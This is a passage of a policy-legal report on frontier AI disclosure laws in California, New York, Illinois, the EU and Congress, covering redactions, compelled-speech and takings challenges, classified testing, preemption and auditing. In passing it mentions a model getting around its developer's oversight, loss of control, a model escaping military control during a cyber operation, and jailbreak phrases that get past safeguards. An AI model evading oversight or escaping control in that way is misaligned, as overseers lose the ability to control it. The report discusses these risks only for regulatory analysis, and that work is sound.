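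- *Intermediate scrutiny*, under the *Central Hudson* case of 1980, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary.
- The most lenient test, from *Zauderer* (1985), applies to commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. The state can usually require them if they are reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome.

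A safety report doesn't much resemble an advertisement, the classic example of commercial speech. But in the Oregon case the Ninth Circuit treated speech as commercial if it tells people about an actual or potential transaction, and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. Judge Bea dissented on this point, arguing that explaining a company's pricing strategy wasn't commercial speech and that the requirement couldn't survive strict scrutiny.

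Courts haven't applied these tests to SB 53. The transparency report on a released model seems fairly safe, since it describes a product that people can buy. The framework is harder to classify because it also covers unreleased models and how the company uses them internally. California could argue that customers have an interest in how carefully their supplier manages its models. Hattingh expects compelled speech to be less of an obstacle than the Takings Clause, as long as the disclosures states require are factual, non-ideological and related to safety.

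### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California is already defending a different AI disclosure law, Assembly Bill 2013, against both kinds of claim. The law, which covers training data, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models released as far back as 2022. It requires developers to post a high-level summary covering at least 12 topics, including the sources of the data, the approximate number of data points and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. Unlike SB 53, it has no exception for trade secrets, as the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out.

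xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a short disclosure of its own the next day. In xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the company asked a federal court in California to stop Attorney General Rob Bonta from enforcing the law while the case continued. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak and is too vague to follow. According to National Law Review, xAI's complaint describes a regime that "hands competitors a roadmap" to how companies train their models.

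On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction, in an order that PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes in detail. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue, because it plainly didn't want to disclose more and the state wouldn't rule out enforcing the law against it.

To support its takings claim, xAI had to identify its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the industry. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had relied on hypotheticals. The company hadn't alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its data-cleaning methods were distinctive. A developer that redacts a framework under SB 53 doesn't have to show anything this specific unless the state sues.

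xAI did better on compelled speech. Bernal found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, since it helps people choose between AI models, and so he applied intermediate scrutiny. He rejected xAI's argument that no consumer could make use of the information. But he didn't yet have enough evidence to decide whether the law goes further than necessary. He wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its case but not a likelihood, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). He also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage, partly because xAI had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own complaint.

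OpenAI and Anthropic have posted their summaries without suing. Sokhansanj describes both as high-level and general, especially OpenAI's. If California accepts summaries like these, the public won't learn much from them, and xAI will struggle to show that the law forces it to reveal anything valuable.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in March and filed its opening brief on 15 May. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), supporting California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared the required summary to an ingredient label and asked the court to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from an advocacy group that also supports the law, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against a model helping with weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this without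 information about the data. A high-level summary might not tell them either. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when CAIDP expected a decision later in the year.

The Supreme Court may change the rules first. PhRMA has asked it to review the Oregon decision, and xAI filed a brief in support. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day* (2026), PhRMA wants the Court to decide whether intermediate scrutiny is the right test for such reporting duties, and whether companies in highly regulated industries can reasonably expect secrecy at all. On 22 June the justices asked the federal government for its views. Morgan cites an estimate that the Court hears 70% to 75% of cases in which it makes this request.

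If PhRMA wins on compelled speech, the ruling could threaten the publication duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, regardless of what developers are allowed to redact. A takings ruling in its favor would matter less to these laws, which already let developers withhold trade secrets, but it could make Hattingh's public-interest limit much harder to enact.

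## Security redactions, classified information and federal law

The two state laws let a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets and on four other grounds: its own cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, and compliance with federal or state law. Readers will probably find these four grounds harder to question than trade secrecy. Someone who doubts that a rival could use a testing method may still hesitate to demand a passage that the company says would help a terrorist.

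### Helping an attacker or sparing the company

Details such as which servers hold a company's unreleased weights and how much copying sets off an alarm would help a thief. A journalist might want to report that an outside reviewer told the company to restrict access eighteen months ago and that it still hasn't done so. Publishing this would embarrass the company, but it would also tell thieves that the weakness exists, so the company can defend redacting it on cybersecurity grounds. That defence mostly disappears once the company fixes the weakness, but neither act expressly requires the company to restore the passage afterwards.

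California's cybersecurity exception covers only redactions that protect "the frontier developer's cybersecurity". If a model finds an unknown flaw in a popular operating system during a hacking test, describing the flaw would endanger everyone who uses the system, but not necessarily the frontier developer. To redact the description, the developer would have to cite public safety instead.

Public safety is probably the broadest ground for redaction, since neither act defines it. It clearly covers the steps of a pathogen recipe that a model got right, or a phrase that reliably gets past the model's safeguards. It shouldn't cover the fact that several of the company's biologists opposed the release. A high overall score on a biology test is less clear, because an attacker could use it to choose a model. But the transparency report exists partly to inform the public about such results, so a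 company that redacted every worrying score for this reason would defeat that purpose.

Suppose an intelligence agency warns a developer about a foreign attempt to steal its model weights. Publishing how the agency found out could expose an informant, while publishing that the company ignored the warning for a month would mainly harm the company. The company makes the first judgement about whether national security justifies a redaction, and it needs neither a security clearance nor an official's agreement. American courts often defer to the federal government on such questions, but a company that made the judgement alone would have a weaker claim to that deference.

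A company can also redact too little. Both acts say that a developer "may" redact, so they don't stop it from publishing information that federal officials would prefer to keep secret. Both also refer only to the security of the United States. If a British agency gave a developer sensitive findings about British power stations, the developer would have to rely on public safety or another ground to redact them.

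Of the grounds for redaction, compliance with other federal or state law leaves a company the least discretion, at least when a statute plainly forbids publication. Federal law can prohibit the release of nuclear weapons data that would help an attacker, for example. A privacy law might justify removing the name of an executive who overruled the company's safety testers, but it's hard to see how it could justify removing the decision. Foreign law is not covered. The EU code is stricter about what signatories send the AI Office, since it accepts redactions only where national security law requires them.

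### What the federal government can classify

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the rules for most classified information in the United States. Section 1.1 lets an authorised official classify information only if all of these conditions hold:

- The information is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the government.
- It falls into a listed category, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods, or scientific matters relating to national security.
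- Its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and the official can identify or describe the damage.

Most of a frontier developer's work does not meet the first condition. A company that trains and tests a model with its own money and staff owns the weights and the results. An official alarmed by the results could ask the company not to publish them but couldn't classify them under the order.

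The answer changes when the government contributes to the work. If an agency pays a developer to build a special version for intelligence analysts, the developer is producing something for the government. If an agency lends it classified test questions, the questions stay classified on the company's premises, and any answers that reveal them will usually be classified too. Selling an agency ordinary access to a commercial model presumably doesn't change the answer. The order defines "control" as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information, so a general power to regulate AI companies doesn't seem to be enough.

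Section 1.7 of the order forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. People with authorised access can also challenge a classification they think is improper. These rules don't stop officials from classifying too much, and an outsider who can't see a document can't easily tell why it was classified. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, by contrast, don't explicitly ban redacting to avoid embarrassment, so a developer that did so would break only the more general rule that a redaction must be necessary.

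### Nuclear data, patents and exports

Nuclear weapons information falls under separate and much stricter rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines *Restricted Data* as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data the government has removed from the category. It covers information even if the government doesn't own it and no official has classified it, so lawyers call such information "born secret".

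In 1979, the federal government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no access to classified documents and had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the Constitution allows a ban on publishing privately generated information.

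When a tester asks about weapons, a frontier model could produce a similar description from scattered public facts. On the government's reading, the transcript might be Restricted Data even if nobody at the company recognised it as secret. The company would then need federal experts to tell it whether the transcript was restricted, which is one reason to involve the government more in nuclear testing than in other testing. No equivalent rule covers biology or hacking. If a company privately discovered an easier way to make a dangerous virus, other laws would limit what it could do with the discovery, but officials couldn't treat it as born secret.

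Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Commissioner for Patents can order an applicant to keep any kind of invention secret, even one in which the government has no property interest, if an agency head considers disclosure a danger to national security. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. But the process starts with a patent application, so the government seldom has the opportunity to issue an order covering training methods that a developer protects as trade secrets.

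Export controls can require a company to get a licence before it sends certain technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States. The Commerce Department's rules generally exclude information already available to the public without restriction, while the State Department's rules on military technical data are stricter. A developer would therefore need to identify which control stopped it from publishing a passage. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold the state laws use. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

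### Where state disclosure gives way

A developer's contract with a federal agency overrides SB 53 only where the two strictly conflict. The act doesn't define a strict conflict, but the natural reading is that the developer can't obey both. On that reading, if a contract requires an agency's permission before the developer publishes test results, the developer should have to ask, and a conflict arises only if the agency refuses.

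This exemption differs from a redaction in several ways. It isn't limited to national security, so a confidentiality clause in a contract with the Department of Agriculture could qualify. It also covers contracts made after SB 53, so an agency and a developer could agree today to keep secret something the act would otherwise require the developer to publish. It could excuse the developer from filing information confidentially with the state, which a redaction can't do. And if the contract forbids the developer even to mention the work, the developer presumably doesn't have to describe or justify what is missing.

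New York's act has no such clause. A developer there would have to justify withholding the secret under one of the redaction grounds in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, or argue that federal law overrides the state's. A contract isn't obviously a "federal or state law", so an unclassified result that an agency wanted kept secret might be exempt in California but not in New York. SB 53 also states that it does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. New York's act doesn't include this statement, but the Constitution makes federal law supreme anyway.

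Both acts also exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk. If the military plans to use a model in a lawful cyber operation, the developer doesn't have to assess that operation in its framework, however much damage it might do. The exclusion is less clear if the model escapes the military's control during the operation. The operation is a federal activity, but a state could argue that the escape is a risk from the developer's product. A developer that wants to avoid discussing this risk can cite the exclusion, and outsiders are unlikely to know enough about the operation to dispute this.

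### A partly classified nuclear test

Anthropic has tested its models for nuclear risks with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Such a partnership could affect what the public learns.

A large developer gives the NNSA early access to a new model. In a secure building, the agency's scientists ask it 200 questions about weapons, 80 of which are classified. The model gets 71% of the unclassified questions right. It does well enough on the classified ones that the scientists conclude it would give real help to a foreign weapons programme, and they classify that conclusion. The contract lets the developer publish unclassified results only with the agency's permission. The developer adds a filter that blocks the relevant requests and prepares to release the model.

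| Part of the evaluation | What restricts it | What the developer does in California |
|---|---|---|
| The 80 classified questions and the answers | Classification, and probably the Restricted Data rules | Leaves them out |
| The scientists' conclusion | Classification | Asks the agency for a version it can publish |
| The 71% score | The contract | Asks permission; if the agency agrees, summarises the result but needn't give the figure |
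| The NNSA's involvement | Nothing, unless the contract forbids mentioning it | Reports it as third-party involvement |
| The new filter | Nothing, if the developer designed it alone | Describes it if adding it was a step that its framework required |

If the agency cooperated, the report might state that the NNSA tested the model and that the developer added safeguards afterwards but can't publish the results. A careful reader might guess that the results were worrying. If the agency refused to let the developer mention the test at all, the report might omit it. The developer still couldn't claim that its tests found no serious nuclear risk, because that would be a false statement about catastrophic risk.

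The developer would be more tempted to run a second, easier test using only public information and publish a reassuring result. Each sentence about that test could be accurate, but the report as a whole might well be misleading, since the developer knew a better test had gone badly. The state would struggle to prove this because the attorney general wouldn't automatically have access to the classified conclusion, and the developer might not have a copy either if the agency kept all the records in its own building. A federal contract could also override the developer's duty to keep the information it redacts.

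Arrangements like this may become more common. GovCIO Media's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers* describes a voluntary federal scheme for assessing the cybersecurity risks of advanced models before release. The White House cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. Better-informed testers could make the models safer, but a federal agency may be able to keep the test results from the public and the states.

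### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

The federal government could also override the state laws altogether. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and directs federal agencies to act against state laws that conflict with it. The order names Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination but not SB 53.

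It requires the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel AI developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The Federal Communications Commission must then consider adopting a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. It is doubtful that the Commission has that power, because Congress created it to regulate communications, and a safety framework doesn't clearly count as one.

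The order also puts financial pressure on states. States whose laws the Commerce Department lists as onerous lose access to part of a federal broadband programme, as far as federal law allows, and agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. This could make SB 53 expensive for California to keep, even if no court rules against it.

Finally, the order created a task force in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The department set it up in January 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, an internal memo listed the grounds for a challenge: that a state law is illegal, unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or conflicts with existing federal regulations. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* notes that creating a task force doesn't displace any state law. Congress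 passed a statute to take over the regulation of airline prices and routes from the states. The administration is seeking a similar result through lawsuits, so it needs judges to agree.

#### The Colorado lawsuit

Colorado was the clearest test of the task force's approach. xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the state's discrimination law, and the Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause by compelling and authorising discrimination. No court ruled on that argument. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced the law on 14 May with a milder one based on notices.

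As of December 2026, the Justice Department doesn't appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The argument it made in Colorado wouldn't help it much against either act, because neither tells developers how to treat different groups of people. xAI's arguments against the Colorado law are more relevant. The company argued that the law's disclosure duties compelled speech, and that the law regulated conduct outside the state and burdened interstate commerce too heavily.

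The interstate argument seems weaker against California than against New York, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. New York can point out that its act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The argument that existing federal regulations conflict with these laws is weaker still, since Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI disclosure law.

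In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a different theory, which the December order had also requested. According to Broadband Breakfast, the commission's proposed statement treats a law like Colorado's as impliedly preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The order directed this theory at laws that force models to alter truthful outputs. SB 53 requires a company to describe its models and doesn't regulate their answers, so the theory hardly applies to it.

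Political pressure has worked better than litigation so far, at least in Utah. A bill there, much like SB 53, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader on 12 February to oppose it. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. The letter suggests the administration objects to transparency laws as well as laws like Colorado's.

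### Preemption bills in Congress

A federal statute could override SB 53 without any of these legal difficulties. The Senate rejected the broadest attempt on 1 July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A House draft bill of June 2026 proposed a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

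The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. Its text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), borrows heavily from SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes lawful federal activity. But the bill would go further in some respects. A theft of model weights or a loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and could also set procedures for redactions and standards for justifying them. Neither state has adopted such standards.

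The bill is narrower in other respects. Its list of subjects for a framework includes how a developer decides whether to use a model internally, but omits California's separate item on managing the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. To count as a large developer, a company would need only $50 million in revenue over three years, but it would also need to have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that time. The spending requirement would reduce the number of companies covered, but the low revenue threshold would include a well-funded laboratory that had hardly begun to sell anything, which SB 53's revenue test excludes.

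Section 9(b) of the bill as introduced would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, which Broadband Breakfast lists as risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bar covers laws already in force, because it could mean obligations that states adopt after the federal act or any that go beyond it. If Congress kept this wording, California would probably have to defend SB 53 in court.

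The November elections changed the bill's direction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month.

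H.R. 9925 was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. The new majorities can then introduce a bill they prefer. But they would need Republican votes to override a presidential veto, and Trump has asked for a law that forbids conflicting state rules rather than one that protects the strictest of them.

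If the federal law were a floor, someone would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or individual provisions, because California's law is stronger than H.R. 9925 on internal use but weaker on incidents. If courts compared provisions, California could keep its stricter ones, and companies would follow a mixture of federal and state rules. States could also presumably add a limit like Hattingh's on redactions under a floor, but a court might treat such a limit as a forbidden new obligation under the July version of the bill.

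### One national standard, or several

The technology industry argues that companies serving the whole country need one set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association's chief economist estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging what SB 53 costs.

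At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, the association's president, added that states may define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Both points are weaker for frontier transparency than for AI law as a whole, because California and New York use almost the same definitions and small businesses are exempt from the heavier duties. The remaining differences, such as incident-reporting deadlines, inconvenience large companies but are hardly a reason to leave a state.

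Classified information is a better argument for a national standard. A federal regulator could employ staff with the right clearances, read the NNSA's conclusion in the example above, and decide whether the developer's public report was misleading. California can't do this without federal cooperation. This is a reason to give the federal government a role in checking the classified material, but not a reason for states to stop requiring companies to publish the rest.

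The states reply that they acted because Congress didn't. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, told the panel that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He also criticised a proposal for three years of preemption, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". In June he and 202 other state lawmakers had warned that the industry would use such a provision to get state measures struck down in court.

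Fiefia accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is a significant concession because most of the risks in SB 53 would cross them. Yet he plans to reintroduce his own bill on safety protocols and incident reporting, presumably because he doesn't expect Congress to act soon. At the same panel, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, proposed that Congress match the strongest protections states have adopted and leave courts to resolve any direct conflicts. Companies would then have a more consistent standard, but they couldn't use preemption to escape their existing duties.

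## Auditors and regulators who can read the unredacted text

Lawmakers can let a company withhold a sensitive passage from the public but have an official or an auditor read it and judge whether the company's public account of it is fair. Drafts of New York's RAISE bill provided for both officials and auditors, but the final act provides for neither. Illinois has since provided for auditors, and the EU relies on officials.

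### What New York removed

The original RAISE bill would have let state officials ask to read a developer's unredacted safety protocol. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, the developer would have had to keep the protocol for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* adds that the developer would also have had to record its tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests.

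An official who doubted a test could therefore have read the passage withheld from the public, then paid a laboratory to repeat the test. The final act includes neither the right of access nor the requirement to keep such detailed records.

Earlier drafts also included third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hunton's account of the version that passed in June 2025 describes only an annual review by the developer itself, so the audits were probably removed before Governor Hochul negotiated her amendments.

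### What the attorneys general can still demand

Both states' attorneys general can use their ordinary powers to demand unredacted text. In California, sections 11180 and 11181 of the Government Code let the attorney general investigate possible violations and subpoena documents before filing a lawsuit. Courts generally enforce such a subpoena if the state has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is specific enough and the documents are reasonably relevant. The attorney general doesn't need proof that the company broke the law.

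New York's equivalent is section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. "Repeated" includes conduct that affects more than one person, so a single misleading transparency report might qualify if many customers relied on it. New York courts also expect the state to show some basis for its inquiry.

Trade secrecy doesn't automatically exempt documents from a subpoena. A company can ask a judge to limit who sees them. In California it can also claim a privilege for trade secrets, but the privilege doesn't apply if it would conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice.

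California's attorney general has the legal power to subpoena almost any redacted passage that federal law doesn't protect, but a subpoena is much less convenient than the right of access New York first proposed. The attorney general has to open an investigation, usually after something in the redacted version looks wrong, and the company can contest the demand in court for months. With a right of access, an official could routinely read every framework and notice problems that nobody suspected. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the enforcement authority of New York's Department of Financial Services as broad, but the department would probably need to adopt a rule before it could read every framework in full.

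### Annual audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in early July 2026. It copies most of California's law and adds an annual audit requirement, which is the first of its kind and absent from California's and New York's laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The requirement, set out in section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

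The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no official has to approve the choice. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm that hires such people could therefore qualify.

The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the job, including the unredacted versions of all published documents. But for security, the developer may make the auditor read the material on its premises, forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require confidentiality.

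The auditor then writes a signed report on whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. The report must describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, and explain what information the auditor reviewed. The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

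The statute doesn't provide for the state to receive full audit reports, although National Law Review reports that the state will get them. Developers must send the state the redacted report, and officials who ask for access also get a version "with redactions". The statute does exempt unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected that officials would sometimes obtain one, perhaps by subpoena.

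| Document | Auditor | State officials | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency reports | Unredacted | Published version | Published version |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | If reasonably necessary for the audit | Confidential filing | Nothing |
| Audit report | Writes it | Redacted copy | Redacted copy and the developer's summary |
| Auditor's notes | Whatever the developer's security rules allow | No right to them under the act | Nothing |

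The act doesn't explicitly tell the auditor to review redactions, but section 10 requires redactions to be necessary, so an auditor checking compliance with that section should check them too. Illinois would then be the first of the three states where someone outside the company routinely compares the published document with the original.

The auditor can't order the company to restore redacted text, and the company also decides what to redact from the auditor's report. For example, a framework might contain a blacked-out paragraph labelled "trade secret: testing method". The auditor finds that the paragraph actually records a decision to cut a biology test from six weeks to three days, and lists the redaction as a material deviation. The company could black out the auditor's description of the paragraph too. It would struggle to justify removing the finding that the redaction was improper,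 because a rival couldn't use that fact. So readers might learn that the company had hidden something without good reason, but not what it was. Hattingh's proposal would go further by letting the attorney general contest the original redaction.

The audit also measures compliance rather than safety, so a developer that sets a very high threshold for biological risk and then follows its framework exactly should pass. The auditor can recommend better ways to ensure compliance, but the act doesn't require an opinion on whether the threshold makes sense. It is also unclear whether "all materials reasonably necessary" includes access to the model itself, which the auditor would need to repeat a test.

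Skipping the audit can cost a large developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. Illinois lets developers follow a federal law instead of its own if the state designates that law as equivalent, and one condition is that it require comparable audits. The FRONTIER Act introduced in Congress would require independent audits, according to National Law Review, but the bill could also stop states from imposing theirs. The Illinois audits don't start until 2028, so Congress has time to replace them before any take place.

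### California's rules for auditors nobody has to hire

Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a frontier developer to have an audit.

The text of the first, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to create a process by 1 January 2028 for designating *independent verification organisations*. These are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI model risks, so their work could go beyond the compliance check in Illinois. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Companies may pay these organisations market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings.

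An earlier version would have given developers a strong reason to use the scheme. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models, and if a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. The enacted law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Dropping the presumption was probably wise, since a private certifier competing for clients could have sold companies protection from lawsuits, but it also leaves developers with less to gain from an outside audit.

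The second bill regulates anyone who audits an AI company's internal controls for compliance with state law. From 1 January 2029, such auditors must join a public registry, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not audit their own work, or assign someone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. The audit report must disclose material gaps in the auditor's access. This stops an auditor who saw only part of the evidence from issuing a clean report without a warning.

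The report goes to the audited company, however, and the law doesn't require the company to show it to the state or the public. According to a 2025 California State Assembly analysis, the bill originally covered only audits required by state statute. No California statute requires one for frontier safety, so that version would have had no effect on SB 53. The enacted definition probably covers a voluntary audit of whether a developer follows its framework.

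The two laws may produce the independent assessors that Ziosi and colleagues call for, but they don't give those assessors any power to see a document that a developer wants to withhold. The November panel's proposal for mandatory testing would give them that power.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU has a public authority read and check what AI companies report. Signatories of its Code of Practice already send the AI Office nearly unredacted Model Reports, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers whether or not they signed the Code. Three articles of the Act set out the Commission's main investigative and corrective powers.

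Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a provider. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents don't settle whether the provider has complied, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk identified in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

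These are formally requests, but a provider can be fined for refusing one or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. California's maximum for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

The power to evaluate models matters most for redactions. An official who only reads documents has to trust that the company wrote the truth. If a company claims in its Model Report that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, the AI Office can run the requests itself, while an Illinois auditor might have to accept the company's test log.

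So far the Commission has mainly requested information. In August 2026 the AI Office sent requests about security practices and asked more than 30 companies about missing summaries of training data. As of December 2026, it doesn't appear to have announced a model evaluation, a market restriction or a fine under the new powers. The security requests could be particularly useful for learning about companies outside the Code, such as Meta, which haven't promised to describe their protections to the AI Office. The public may not learn the answers, because the Act's confidentiality rules apply to them.

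### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Some companies have offered outsiders access that no law requires. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

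An evaluator inside the company could notice what an annual auditor would miss. During the Hugging Face attack, someone with access to OpenAI's logs might have raised the alarm before the victim did. An Illinois auditor could arrive eleven months later and find only what the company had recorded.

The weakness of a voluntary arrangement is that the company can set its terms and end it. OpenAI, for instance, restricted what METR and Redwood Research could examine after the Hugging Face attack. An embedded evaluator would need guaranteed access to specified models and records, and guaranteed freedom to publish, before outsiders could take its silence as a good sign.

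The White House accord of 29 September is broader but less demanding. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The accord includes Meta, which declined to sign the EU code.

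Companies could give some of these promises legal force by writing them into their safety frameworks, which California already requires large developers to follow. Readers can check whether the frameworks include them.

### Independence, capacity and leaks

An auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to go easy on the client. Illinois forbids tying an auditor's pay to the result of the audit, but an auditor may still lose the client after a harsh report. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment on environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Under the usual system, factories hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was above it. For a random group of factories,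 the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others re-measure some of the readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It is also easier to re-measure smoke from a chimney than to repeat a judgement about a company's internal controls. Still, Illinois left out the main features that the researchers tested. The state could choose the auditors itself and still have developers fund the audits. Defenders of the present law can point out that the lead auditor has to sign the report, which must also disclose conflicts of interest and name the people involved. Those rules put an auditor's reputation at stake, although a developer might try to redact some of the details.

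There may also be too few people who can do the work. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but barely exist for frontier AI safety. California's AB 1405 requires industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which implies that they may not be. Experts in this field also often work for the developers or help them design their tests. Under AB 1405, a laboratory that designed a developer's biology test couldn't audit that test. The number of audits won't be the problem, since Illinois uses the same thresholds as California and probably covers fewer than ten companies.

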